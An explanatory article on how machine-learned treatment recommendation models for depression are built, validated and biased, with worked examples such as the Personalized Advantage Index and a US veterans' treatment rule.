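# Safety and reliability of machine-learned treatment recommendations in mental health care

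## How a system learns to recommend a treatment

A treatment recommendation system in mental health care is software that suggests a treatment for an individual patient to a clinician. Its suggestions come from a model, a set of numerical relationships that a computer has estimated, or "learned", from data on earlier patients, their treatments and their outcomes. Most of these systems deal with depression and address routine choices, such as which antidepressant to start with, or whether a patient should take medication or see a therapist. The clinician can choose a different treatment, but a system that ranks treatments wrongly can still leave a patient for weeks or months on one that was less likely to help. A system that worked well when its makers tested it may also work less well on different patients or some years later.

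### Why the choice is largely trial and error

About one in six adults has major depressive disorder, the formal diagnosis for clinical depression, at some point in life. A clinician who prescribes medication usually chooses a drug using a guideline, waits some weeks, and changes the plan if the symptoms have not eased. The systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of roughly 42 to 53 percent. Response usually means a patient's symptom score has fallen by at least half.

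The best-known figures on what happens next come from STAR\*D, a large US trial in which patients who had not recovered on one treatment moved to another. *Systematic review of structured care pathways in major depressive disorder* reports that 37 percent of patients had reached remission (few or no remaining symptoms) after one step, 56 percent after two, 62 percent after three and 67 percent after four, which leaves a third who had not reached it after four treatments. These figures may overstate how well the treatments worked. *Restoring STAR\*D*, a 2025 reanalysis of the patient-level data, concluded that many of the published findings differ from what the trial's own protocol would have produced. In one comparison of add-on drugs, the reanalysis removed 124 of 565 patients, some of whom had scores low enough to count as recovered when they entered the second step.

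Clinicians cannot simply start everyone on the best treatment, because no treatment is clearly best on average. Lorenzo-Luaces, Peipert and colleagues (2020) point out in their critical review, *Personalized Medicine and Cognitive Behavioral Therapies for Depression*, that cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that works on patterns of thought and behavior, appears to do about as well as antidepressants over the first months. The hope is that these similar averages hide individual differences, and that some patients would do better on CBT and others on antidepressants.

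Single characteristics have not identified those patients well. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 1,766 patients in which the results of CBT relative to antidepressants did not differ between men and women. They also cite a review of 29 studies in which patients who got the psychological treatment they preferred dropped out less often but did not improve more. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), clinical subtypes of depression, genetic tests and brain imaging have not reliably predicted response to particular drugs either. This is the main reason researchers turned to models that combine many weak predictors.

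### What the data consist of

Health records provide the largest datasets, with diagnoses, prescriptions and visits for tens of thousands of people. They often lack a measure of whether the patient felt better, so researchers have to use a substitute measure. One study that He and colleagues reviewed drew on 77,226 patients at two sites and counted a treatment as stable if the patient kept filling prescriptions for at least 90 days. Records also reflect clinicians' reasons for choosing a treatment, which can distort comparisons between treatments (confounding by indication).

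Randomized trials avoid that distortion because they assign treatments at random. But they are much smaller, and their patients are less varied. In an earlier review that Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite, more than 85 percent of depression trials excluded people with a substance use disorder, a condition that roughly half of people with major depression have at some point in their lives.

Both kinds of data may include symptom scales, which turn a patient's condition into a number. Four of them recur throughout this field:

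- The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression form that the patient fills in, with a total from 0 to 27, where higher is worse.
- The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety form, also for the patient, with a total from 0 to 21.
- The Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression is a clinician's rating, from 0 to 52 in its usual 17-item version, and a score of 7 or less commonly counts as remission.
- The Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) is a ten-item clinician's rating from 0 to 60, and scores of about 10 or less often count as remission.

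A score can be an input to the model, the outcome it predicts, or both. *Comorbid anxiety predicts lower odds of depression improvement during smartphone-delivered psychotherapy* (2024) used PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores as inputs and excluded anyone whose first PHQ-9 score was below 10. Of the 754 people who qualified, 35 percent had supplied only demographic details and that first PHQ-9, so the researchers dropped them and trained the model on the remaining 493. Such gaps are common when data depend on patients filling in forms, and patients who skip the forms may well differ from those who complete them.

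### Predicting an outcome and predicting a difference

A prognostic prediction forecasts how a patient will fare, for example that a 56-year-old with long-standing depression will probably still have marked symptoms after four months. This is useful, but it does not help the clinician choose a treatment, because the patient might do equally badly on every available one.

Choosing requires the differential treatment effect: the gap between the patient's expected outcomes under two treatments. For treatments A and B and a patient with characteristics x, it is

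effect(x) = E[outcome under A | x] − E[outcome under B | x]

where E[… | x] stands for the average outcome among patients who share those characteristics. If the outcome is a symptom score, lower is better, so a negative result favors A. A treatment rule is then a function that takes x and returns a recommendation, in the simplest case A whenever the difference is below zero and B whenever it is above.

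Researchers sort patient characteristics into two groups. Prognostic variables are associated with better or worse outcomes whatever the treatment. Prescriptive variables, or moderators, are associated with how much outcomes differ between treatments, and they appear in a statistical model as an interaction between the characteristic and the treatment. Some moderators reverse the ranking, so that treatment A is better for young patients and treatment B for old ones. Others change only how much better one treatment is than the other. If symptom outcomes are all that matters, only a moderator that reverses the ranking is a reason to give different patients different treatments. But a moderator that shrinks the difference to nothing can still matter if one treatment is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

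Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under each of two treatments. Someone who took an antidepressant and ended with a Hamilton score of 9 might have ended at 5 or 15 with therapy, and no later measurement can show what that score would have been. Giving the second treatment after the first does not solve the problem, because by then the illness has changed and the first treatment may have left lasting effects. Researchers can check an ordinary forecast by waiting for the outcome, but they can test a predicted difference between treatments only by comparing groups, not for one person.

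Many published models do not properly compare treatments. Among 5,370 records, He and colleagues found 19 studies that covered two or more drug treatments, and most did not formally separate prognostic from prescriptive features. A common design was to train one model per drug. The difference between two such models' forecasts may partly reflect which patients were in each training set rather than how the drugs differ. Only one of the 19 studies used a single model to rank drugs for each patient.

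It is also unclear how much patients differ in their response to treatment. If an antidepressant helped some patients greatly and others not at all, one might expect final scores to vary more on the drug than on a placebo. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite two analyses in which the spread was practically the same, and one that attributes this result to the use of study-level summaries instead of individual patients' data. The dispute is unresolved, and it concerns drugs compared with placebo, not with therapy. Still, it suggests that anyone who reports a very large benefit from matching patients to treatments needs to explain it.

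### A worked example: the Personalized Advantage Index

DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014) introduced the field's standard method in *The Personalized Advantage Index*. They used data from a trial that randomly assigned people with moderate to severe depression to 16 weeks of either CBT or the antidepressant paroxetine. Final Hamilton depression scores were available for 154 patients, 104 on medication and 50 in therapy. For each patient, the researchers predicted the final score under each treatment and subtracted one prediction from the other. The difference is the Personalized Advantage Index. Its sign shows which treatment has the better predicted score, and its size is the predicted advantage in Hamilton points.

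Nine characteristics went into the model. Four were prognostic: severity at the start, age, whether the depression was chronic, and a score on a short test of intellectual functioning. Five were prescriptive: marital status, employment, stressful life events, personality disorder, and the number of antidepressants the patient had already tried. The model was a linear regression on the square root of the final score, because the raw scores were too lopsided for the usual method. It adds up a shared part S, which is the same under both treatments, and a treatment part D, which counts as plus D for therapy and minus D for medication:

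√(predicted score in CBT) = S + D  
√(predicted score on medication) = S − D

Suppose a woman is single and employed, has a personality disorder and non-chronic depression, and has never taken an antidepressant. She is in the sample's average or middle category on every other variable, so those variables contribute zero. The sums below use the weights that DeRubeis and colleagues published for one of their models.

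| Characteristic | Adds to S | Adds to D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.150 | −0.210 |
| Single | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Employed | −0.250 | 0.258 |
| Personality disorder | 0.085 | 0.165 |
| No earlier antidepressant | −0.202 | 0.061 |
| Depression not chronic | −0.195 | 0 |
| Total | 2.813 | 0.549 |

Her predicted final score is (2.813 + 0.549)², or about 11.3, in therapy and (2.813 − 0.549)², or about 5.1, on medication. Her index is 6.2 points in favor of medication, twice the 3-point threshold for clinical significance in British guidance at the time.

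Now suppose she is married. Her S falls to 2.363 and her D to almost zero, so the model predicts about 5.6 under either treatment and does not favor either one. Changing this one yes-or-no answer removes a predicted six-point advantage, and the weight on that answer was estimated from data on 153 people.

The squaring also makes the index depend on the patient's prognosis. The index is (S + D)² − (S − D)², which equals 4SD, so it grows with S as well as with D. In points, a patient with a poor prognosis gets a larger index than a patient with a good prognosis and the same treatment part, and is therefore more likely to cross the 3-point line. Huibers, Cohen and colleagues (2015) applied the same method to another trial in *Predicting Optimal Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy or Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Individuals*. They write that only the moderators determine the size of the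 index, which is true on the square-root scale but not in points.

### Checking the index against what happened

The team fitted the model 154 times so that no patient's data influenced their own forecast. Each time, they left out one patient, estimated the weights from the other 153, and used those weights to forecast the outcome for the patient left out. Random assignment made a fair test possible, because some patients had received the treatment the index later favored for them and others had received the other one. If the index can identify the better treatment, the first group should have ended with fewer symptoms.

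Across all 154 patients, those who received their indicated treatment did slightly better, finishing 1.78 points lower on the Hamilton scale than those who did not. The standardized difference (d) was 0.28, or just over a quarter of the typical spread between patients. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.60, so chance alone could explain the difference. Among the 92 patients whose index was at least 3 points, the difference was 3.58 points (d = 0.58, interval 0.17 to 1.01), which is statistically significant. Antidepressants typically beat placebo by 2 to 3 points on the same scale.

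The second result attracted attention, but the index had predicted an average advantage of 4.2 points across the full sample, and the observed gap was less than half of that. Individual forecasts missed the actual final score by 4.9 points on average, more than the average advantage the index had predicted. Huibers and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 134 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or interpersonal psychotherapy, a talking therapy that focuses on relationships. The average predicted advantage was 8.9 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that patients fill in, while the observed gap was 6.0 points (d = 0.51).

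One likely cause is how the variables were chosen. The nine characteristics in the 2014 study had been identified in three earlier papers using data from the same trial. Leaving a patient out when estimating the weights does not undo this, because that patient's outcome had already influenced which variables were selected. Suppose a team screens 60 characteristics that have no bearing on which treatment works, using the usual 5 percent threshold. About three will pass by chance, and they will seem to predict well in the same patients because the chance patterns that got them selected are still in the data. Lorenzo-Luaces, who worked on both the 2014 study and the later review, calls this by its established name, double-dipping. Such chance patterns tend to be larger in smaller samples. The original search was not blind, however, since the trial had collected several of the characteristics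 because prior research pointed to them.

Testing an index on patients from another trial gives a better idea of how well it works for new patients. In *Cross-trial prediction in psychotherapy*, van Bronswijk, Bruijniks and colleagues (2021) built an index in each of two Dutch trials of the same two talking therapies, then tested each index on the other trial. The index from the trial that Huibers and colleagues had used had an effect size of d = 0.57 in its own trial and 0.16 in the other. The second index had an effect size of 0.20 in its own trial and 0.27 in the other. Neither cross-trial result was statistically significant.

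Double-dipping does not always inflate the result. In *Precision medicine for long-term depression outcomes using the Personalized Advantage Index approach*, van Bronswijk, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) studied depression over a 17-month follow-up. When they chose variables on the full sample, d was 0.23. When they repeated the selection from scratch without the held-out patients, it was 0.32. With 151 patients, the two figures are hardly distinguishable, so this is only weak evidence against assuming that every such effect is an artifact. Their long-term index also correlated only weakly (0.33) with the index that Huibers and colleagues had built for the end of treatment in the same trial, so the recommended therapy can depend on whether the goal is for the patient to be well in seven months or over the following year and a half.

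Sample size is probably the more basic obstacle. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a study needs at least 300 patients per treatment to detect a worthwhile gain from matching. The median in the studies they reviewed was 112, and none fully met the standard.

The natural remedy is a new trial that randomly assigns patients to treatment with or without the algorithm's guidance. DeRubeis and colleagues proposed one. Few such trials exist, and an early one with a different kind of algorithm was not encouraging. In *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*, researchers randomized 913 patients to usual care or to antidepressant treatment guided by predictions from symptom reports and behavioral tests. After eight weeks, 55.9 percent had responded with the algorithm and 51.8 percent without it, a difference that could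 easily be due to chance, although anxiety fell more in the algorithm group.

### Is the forecast specific to the treatment?

A model that learns from only one treatment can still inform the choice between treatments if its predictions hold for that treatment and fail for the alternative. *Machine Learning Model for Response to Internet-Delivered CBT vs Antidepressant Medication* (2025), published in JAMA Network Open by a team at Trinity College Dublin, tested this. The researchers followed 776 people starting online CBT with some clinician support and 107 starting an antidepressant. The therapy patients came from an Irish charity and an English health service clinic, and the medication patients came through advertisements around the world. Everyone completed questionnaires and cognitive tests online, a method that Lee, Palacios and colleagues (2023) had described in *The Precision in Psychiatry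 (PIP) study*.

The team trained a model on part of the therapy group to predict how much depression scores would change over four weeks. The best version used 27 predictors, the most important being how depressed people were at the start and how much they expected the treatment to help. It explained 18.8 percent of the variation in improvement among therapy patients it had not been trained on, and 17.9 percent among medication patients. The model therefore predicted who tends to improve over a month but captured almost nothing specific to therapy.

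In the two groups, 24 and 34 percent of patients were also receiving the other treatment, so the researchers trained a second model on 181 people who had received only online therapy. It accounted for 19.3 percent of the variation among therapy-only patients and 10.8 percent among 71 people who took only medication. The second model looks more specific to therapy, though 71 people is a small sample for this comparison. Trinity College Dublin's announcement, *Machine learning could help predict how people with depression respond to treatment* (2026), described "the model" as accounting for 19 percent and as specific to digital therapy, but the claim of specificity fits only the second model.

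Even the retrained version cannot recommend one treatment over another. It predicts improvement with online therapy but not with medication, so the expected benefits cannot be compared. A patient with a poor forecast might do better on a drug or might do badly on both. Patients were also not randomly assigned to treatments, so a forecast might be less accurate in another treatment group because the patients differ, not because the treatments do. The study is best read as a warning about the many models that predict response to one treatment and have never been tested on patients receiving another.

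### The vocabulary of testing

Developers describe a model's accuracy in two main ways. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients who will have an outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. If a model that predicts recovery has an AUC of 0.75, it will give a randomly chosen patient who recovers a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who does not three times out of four. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. Among 100 patients with a predicted 30 percent chance of remission, about 30 should remit.

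A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since cutting every probability in half leaves the ranking unchanged. If a model overstates the chances on drug A by ten percentage points and gets drug B right, it will recommend A too often, however well it ranks patients within each drug. He and colleagues found that hardly any of the 19 antidepressant studies reported calibration, while many reported AUC values, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. The highest values came mostly from small samples without an external test. Neither measure alone shows whether the predicted *difference* between treatments is correct.

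The source of the test patients matters as much as the measure. *Internal validation* uses held-back data from the same source, as when DeRubeis and colleagues left out one trial patient at a time. *Temporal validation* uses later patients from the same service. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Kravchenko, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a model that predicts improvement after online CBT but does not choose between treatments. *External validation* uses data from a different source, as when the model from each of the two Dutch trials was tested on the other trial's data.

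External tests are the most demanding and among the least common. Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024), in *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, describe them as rare across mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, and He and colleagues counted them in 7 of their 19 studies. Models usually perform worse in these tests. One set of drug models averaged 70.1 percent accuracy on patients from its own source, and the only model its developers tested elsewhere reached 61.3 percent. There are exceptions, including a model of symptom clusters that held up on independent trials.

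When performance does drop, the cause is often suspected to be *population shift*, a difference between the patients or care a model learned from and those it is used on. The 2014 index, for example, was developed using data from people with Hamilton scores of 20 or more, so a clinic that applied it to mildly depressed patients would be relying on weights estimated without any such patients. Shift that builds up over time in one service is called *drift*. An ordinary change, such as a clinic moving most of its therapy online, might cause it.

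How developers can respond to such changes depends on how they built the system. A *locked model* keeps its parameters fixed until someone releases a new version, as when a clinic adopts the printed weights of the 2014 index and leaves them unchanged for five years. Such a model can go out of date without anyone noticing. A *continually learning model* changes its parameters during use as new patient data arrive, so a patient assessed on Friday might get a different recommendation from one who gave identical answers on Monday. This may keep the model up to date, but the version in use soon differs from the one that passed validation.

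## Treatment rules learned from health records alone

*Integrative learning of individualized treatment rules from multiple studies* (2026) describes how most depression trials are too small to support reliable treatment rules. Several teams have therefore tried to learn rules from health records, which cover many more patients. The larger samples make chance patterns less of a concern, but they do not remove the effect of clinicians' reasons for choosing each treatment.

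### A rule for US veterans

The main example comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health system for US military veterans. In *Developing an individualized treatment rule for Veterans with major depressive disorder*, Zainal, Bossarte and colleagues (2024) used the records of 43,470 outpatients who began treatment for depression between October 2015 and December 2016. All attended primary care clinics with mental health staff on site. The team excluded anyone the VHA had treated for depression in the previous year, and anyone with a recent suicide attempt or a history of bipolar disorder or psychosis.

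The researchers grouped patients by what happened at the first visit. Of these patients, 46.9 percent received only an antidepressant prescription, 39.7 percent saw a therapist or got an appointment with one, and 13.4 percent received both. The study therefore compares first decisions rather than completed treatments, so a patient who got a therapy appointment but never attended it still counts as a therapy patient.

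Symptom scores were not available for everyone, so the team chose an outcome that the VHA records for all its patients: a suicide attempt, a psychiatric emergency or urgent care visit, a psychiatric hospitalization, or death by suicide within a year. At least one of these events occurred in 8.6 percent of patients. Zainal and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that minimizes such events might not be the best for relieving symptoms.

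The model could use 5,865 variables, including diagnoses, prescriptions, housing problems, and characteristics of the patient's clinic, neighborhood and county. It lacked data on how severe the depression was at the start and which treatment the patient wanted, both of which are important.

### Why a good treatment can look bad

An invented example shows why it matters when records omit severity. On either drug A or drug B, 60 percent of mildly depressed patients and 30 percent of severely depressed patients recover. Clinicians wrongly believe B is stronger, so they give it to most of their severely depressed patients.

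| Severity | Patients on A | Recovered on A | Patients on B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Severe | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 180 (36%) |

Overall, B looks 18 percentage points worse, although no patient would have done better on A. This is confounding by indication. Patients received B because their illness was more severe, and severity also lowers the chance of recovery.

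If the records include severity, the simplest fix is to stratify, or compare the drugs separately among mild and severe patients, and the gap then disappears. Weighting gives the same answer and works better when there are many characteristics to account for. Each patient is given a weight of one divided by the probability of receiving the drug they actually received. A severe patient had a 20 percent chance of getting A, so each of the 100 who got it counts as five people. A mild patient had an 80 percent chance and counts as 1.25. The weighted patients on A represent 500 mild and 500 severe cases, of whom 300 and 150 recover, or 45 percent overall. The same calculation for B also gives 45 percent.

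If nobody recorded severity, neither repair works. Every patient appears to have had a 50 percent chance of getting each drug, so everyone gets a weight of two and the 18-point gap doesn't change.

Real records usually fall in between because they contain some information about severity. Suppose half of the severe patients and none of the mild ones have an earlier hospital admission on file. Stratifying by admission narrows the gap from 18 points to 12.5, which is still badly wrong. Thousands of variables may together be a good proxy for severity, or they may all lack the same information about it.

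Treatment rules can also be wrong when confounding varies from place to place. Suppose clinicians in a rural county reserve B for severe cases, as in the table, while clinicians in a nearby city choose between the drugs without regard to severity. B will look worse than A in the county and equally good in the city. A model without severity data will wrongly infer that the better drug depends on where patients live, and it will recommend A to rural patients even though A works no better for them. Testing the model on held-back records will not expose the error, because they contain the same distortion.

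Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025), who also worked on the veterans' study, set out the assumptions behind such adjustments in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*. The probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives a treatment is called the propensity score. It must be above zero for every patient and every treatment, and researchers can check this. If a hospital admits every suicidal patient with severely disturbed thinking, researchers cannot learn from its records how such patients would have fared at home. Adjustment also requires that the choice of treatment was as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics. No statistical test can confirm this, so researchers have to judge it from what they know about how clinicians decide.

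Severity probably influences treatment in the VHA. In *Treatment Differences in Primary and Specialty Settings in Veterans with Major Depression*, Puac-Polanco, Leung and colleagues describe a policy of treating mild to moderate cases in primary care and referring severe or complex ones to specialists, though they say it was unclear how closely clinicians followed it. Zainal and colleagues studied only primary care clinics, so they may have excluded many of the most severe cases. That would narrow the differences in severity between treatment groups but not remove them.

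### How the veterans' rule performed

The team built the rule on 70 percent of the patients and tested it on the other 30 percent. They used a causal forest, a method that averages many decision trees. For each patient, the method first estimates the expected outcome under each treatment and the chance of receiving it. It then splits patients by characteristics, such as being over a certain age, to separate those for whom the treatments differ a lot in effect from those for whom they differ little. An ordinary decision tree would look for groups with different outcomes instead. The rule recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk.

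The adjustment was "doubly robust", meaning it gives the right answer if either the model of treatment choice or the model of outcomes is correct. Both models can be wrong if severity affects both treatment choice and outcomes and the data contain no good substitute for it.

Across the whole sample, the adjusted event rates hardly differed: 9.1 percent for medication, 8.5 percent for therapy and 8.8 percent for both together. The next table gives the adjusted rates in the test patients, grouped by what the rule recommended.

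| Rule recommends | Share of patients | Events on medication only | Events on therapy only | Events on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | 55.0% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Both | 36.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| Medication only | 8.5% | 7.1% | 8.7% | 8.8% |

Only the differences in the top row were statistically significant. Patients in that row who received therapy alone had a roughly 20 percent lower risk than those who received the alternatives. Preventing an event in one of these patients would require giving 60 to 70 of them therapy instead of medication. Among patients for whom the rule recommended both treatments, those who received both had the highest event rate, although this could be due to chance.

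Zainal and colleagues therefore considered a simpler plan that would give therapy alone to the patients in the top row and medication, the cheapest option, to everyone else. They estimated that this would lower the overall event rate from 8.6 to 8.0 percent. The share of patients in therapy would hardly change, but far fewer would take medication.

However, giving everyone therapy alone would do almost as well. Weighting the table's rates by the size of each group gives 8.0 percent under the plan and 8.1 percent with therapy for all. The rule would mainly be useful for deciding who gets therapy first when there are not enough therapists, as the researchers also suggest. Patients at these clinics often wait up to eight weeks to see a therapist.

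Confounding might explain some of the results. By a standard measure of importance, characteristics of the patient's area accounted for 93.5 percent of the influence on the recommendation for therapy, and the most important was poor access to medical care in the county. Living in such a county might change which treatment works better, but local staffing also affects who can see a therapist quickly, and distance from a hospital affects who gets admitted. The researchers warn against interpreting important predictors as causes.

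They also note that an earlier pooled analysis of trials had found a clear average advantage for therapy alone on a similar outcome. Their own sample was large enough to detect an advantage of that size, but they did not find one. Either the advantage of therapy is smaller in the VHA, or remaining bias hid part of it.

One alternative they suggest, which does not require data on severity, is to compare the patients of doctors who refer most of their depressed patients to therapy with the patients of doctors who mostly prescribe medication. If patients end up with one doctor or another more or less by chance, this comparison works somewhat like a trial. It fails if doctors who favor therapy also differ in other ways that affect their patients.

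A trial would give a more convincing answer, and it could be inexpensive because the VHA could show the rule's recommendation to a random half of clinicians and follow events through its existing records. The team's plain-language summary, *Tailoring Depression Treatment for Veterans*, says it is unclear whether such a small effect justifies a trial. There seems to be no later test of the rule. *Optimizing treatment for depression in primary care using psychotherapy versus antidepressant medication*, by Pozuelo, Lahiri and colleagues, describes a randomized comparison of the two treatments in a low-resource setting, which will avoid confounding by indication but does not test the veterans' rule.

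### Estimating a rule's value from old records

Researchers often want to know how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed a rule. Records can provide an estimate, because some patients will have received the recommended treatment anyway. The usual method averages their outcomes and gives each one a weight of one over the probability of the treatment they received:

value = (1/n) × Σ [match × outcome ÷ probability of the treatment received]

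Here n is the total number of patients, and "match" is 1 if the patient's treatment agreed with the rule and 0 if it did not. A matching patient who had a 50 percent chance of matching counts twice, once for themselves and once for a similar patient who received a different treatment.

In this invented example, the outcome is the final PHQ-9 score, so lower is better.

| Patient | Rule | Received | Probability | Weight if matched | Final score | Weight × score |
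|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.50 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | A | B | 0.50 | no match | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | B | B | 0.50 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | B | A | 0.60 | no match | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | A | A | 0.80 | 1.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | B | B | 0.05 | 20 | 15 | 300 |

The last column adds up to 333, and dividing by six patients gives 55.5, although the scale's maximum is 27. The formula can give impossible results like this in a small sample. It is correct on average over many samples because 19 times out of 20 a patient like number 6 would have received A and contributed nothing.

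A common fix is to divide by the sum of the weights, here 25.25, instead of by the number of patients. This gives an estimate of 13.2, which is a possible score, but patient 6 still accounts for 79 percent of the weight. If patient 6 had finished with a score of 3 instead of 15, the estimate would have been 3.7, and the rule would seem to leave patients with almost no symptoms instead of moderate depression.

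Researchers can measure the problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 1.6, so the four matching patients provide little more information than one or two equally weighted patients would. Researchers can also cap the weights. Treating any probability below 0.10 as 0.10 halves patient 6's weight and gives an estimate of 12.0. Capping makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, because patients like patient 6 then count for less than they should.

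When a rule departs from what clinicians normally do, few patients in the records will have received the treatment it recommends. The records therefore provide the least evidence about the recommendations that would change practice most. If the records omit the severity of patients' illness, the estimated probabilities of receiving each treatment will be wrong, however many patients there are.

### When patients stop filling in questionnaires

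Symptom scores in routine records come from patients who are still attending and willing to fill in forms. Some people stop because they feel better, others because the treatment is not helping or the side effects are unpleasant. If these reasons differ between treatments, the recorded scores can make the worse treatment look better.

A comparison of two treatments can be unfair even when equal numbers of patients complete the last form. For example, treatments A and B might each have 100 patients, of whom 50 recover and finish with a PHQ-9 score of 5 and 50 remain unwell and finish with 15. The true average is 10 for both treatments. With A, most recovered patients see no reason to come back, so only 20 of them complete the form, compared with 40 of those who are still unwell. With B, many patients who are still unwell leave because of side effects, so only 20 of them complete the form,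 compared with 40 of those who recovered. Each treatment has 60 completed forms, but the average score on those forms is 11.7 for A and 8.3 for B.

Weighting can correct for missing final scores if recorded information, such as the previous score, explains who stops responding, but not if stopping depends on the missing score itself.

The veterans' study avoided the problem by using events that the VHA records for everyone. The largest study in the review by He and colleagues instead counted treatment as successful if patients kept filling prescriptions for at least 90 days. This measure misclassifies patients who recover and stop after 80 days, as well as those who keep filling prescriptions without improving.

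Others try to recover the missing information from the records. *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* (Sheu, Magdamo and colleagues, 2026) uses deep learning, a method based on large neural networks, to identify which patients responded. Language software can also estimate PHQ-9 scores from clinicians' notes, but patients who never came back have no later notes to analyze.

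Asking patients for scores at every visit helps more. NHS Talking Therapies, England's national program for depression and anxiety, does this, so even patients who drop out leave a last score. In *Applying precision methods to treatment selection for moderate/severe depression*, Moggia, Saxon and colleagues (2023) used these last scores to test a treatment rule, but still had to discard 1,965 of 6,049 patients who were missing at least one variable.

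### German and English rules for choosing a talking therapy

*Personalized treatment selection in routine care* (2021) used records of 1,379 German outpatients with various disorders who had received either CBT or psychodynamic therapy, which explores how past experience and unconscious feelings affect the patient. The researchers used 966 of these patients to build a rule for recommending one of the two therapies. Among those 966, patients who had received the recommended therapy did significantly better than those who had not. Among the 413 patients held back to test the rule, the difference was not significant.

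The result was clearer in the half of the held-back patients with the largest predicted benefit. Their scores on a general symptom questionnaire fell by 52.6 percent with the recommended therapy and by 38.4 percent with the other (d = 0.33, interval 0.06 to 0.61).

The English study concerned the choice between CBT and person-centered experiential therapy, a less directive form of counseling. Moggia and colleagues cite an earlier rule for this choice, learned from the English program's records. Of patients who received the therapy it recommended, 62.5 percent improved reliably, compared with 41.7 percent of the others. Those patients had not been randomly assigned to a therapy, so Moggia and colleagues turned to a trial from the program's service in Sheffield. They used only the 255 of its 510 patients who had completed treatment and follow-up. Selecting patients this way can bring back some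 of the imbalance that randomization removes.

They built two rules from these 255 people's data. The full-data rule could use 129 variables, including answers to individual questions and measures of resilience and of how much patients expected each therapy to help. The routine-data rule could use only data the national program already collects. After six months, patients who had received the therapy the full-data rule recommended were better off than the others by d = 0.65, compared with 0.19 for the routine-data rule.

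Both rules came from the same trial patients, so this result does not compare trial data with health records. The extra questionnaires may explain part of the gap. Another part probably arose because the team used the same patients to choose variables and to test the forecasts. It screened the 129 variables on 140 patients in one therapy and 115 in the other, and only afterward left out one patient at a time to check the forecasts. Some of the patterns it found seem fragile, for example that counseling suited employed women and unemployed men while CBT suited unemployed women and employed men. Nobody has tested the full-data rule on other patients, because the national program does not collect the variables it needs.

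The researchers tested the routine-data rule on 255 other patients from the Sheffield service, selected to resemble the trial group. At the last therapy session, the difference was d = 0.21, with an interval that just reached zero. This was less than half the last-session difference in the trial patients, which was d = 0.48. Moggia and colleagues regard the similarity between 0.21 and the trial's 0.19 as evidence that the rule replicates, but the 0.19 comes from scores six months after randomization.

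Clinicians and patients had also chosen the therapies in this second group, so even the 0.21 may not come entirely from matching. CBT made up 67 percent of the treatments that agreed with the rule and 44 percent of those that did not. If the CBT patients did better for any reason, the rule would appear to work even if it matched patients to treatments poorly.

As in Germany, the result was stronger among patients with large predicted differences (d = 0.38 in 168 people). One would expect this if the rule works for some patients and makes little difference for the rest, and the researchers suggest letting the rest choose by preference. In unrandomized data, however, confounding that varies between patients also produces large predicted differences, so the records may be most misleading for these patients.

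### Recent work on switching antidepressants

Two 2026 studies address what to do after a patient has started treatment. Both use trial data, but neither trial randomly assigned patients to switch treatments or stay on the same one, so the studies share some of the weaknesses of those based on health records.

*Estimating Treatment Effects for Depression in Longitudinal Therapy Switching Settings* (Qin, Katzman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 836 patients in Eli Lilly's drug trial program. Pairing consecutive visits gave 6,430 examples of a treatment followed by the next Hamilton score. In raw comparisons, three of the drug regimens appeared to beat a standard dose of duloxetine by 6 to 7 points. After adjustment with a causal forest, the advantages were 0.3 to 0.9 points. If the adjustment is roughly right, about nine tenths of the apparent benefit came from differences between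 patients.

Some details of the study are hard to reconcile. It describes paroxetine as a drug for severe cases, with average scores 50 percent higher than on the standard dose, yet in its raw comparison paroxetine patients score about 6 points lower. It also uses the inverse-probability formula to estimate an average next score of 2.05 under the forest's recommendations. An average that low would mean almost everyone was well, but about half of the test visits belonged to patients with scores of 15 or more, and the predicted average differences between drugs were under a point. The cause may be that the formula divides by all patients, which makes the result too low if fewer patients match the rule than the estimated probabilities imply. Extreme weights are a less likely cause, since the effective sample size was 884 out of 964.

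*Precision medicine for depression* (Mulsant, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied US veterans in a trial that had randomly assigned 1,944 people to treatment with or without genetic testing to guide drug choice. Among the 1,307 who had not responded after four weeks, the study looked for characteristics that predicted a response by week 12. The chance of responding ranged from 11.1 percent in the least promising group to 39.9 percent in the most promising. The resulting tool labels 77 percent of these patients as candidates for a change of treatment.

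The tool predicts prognosis, so its predictions are not evidence that changing treatment would help. Post-traumatic stress disorder and poor physical health were among the characteristics that predicted a poor response, and they might hinder recovery on any drug. Mulsant and colleagues describe the tool as preliminary and say it needs testing on other patients.

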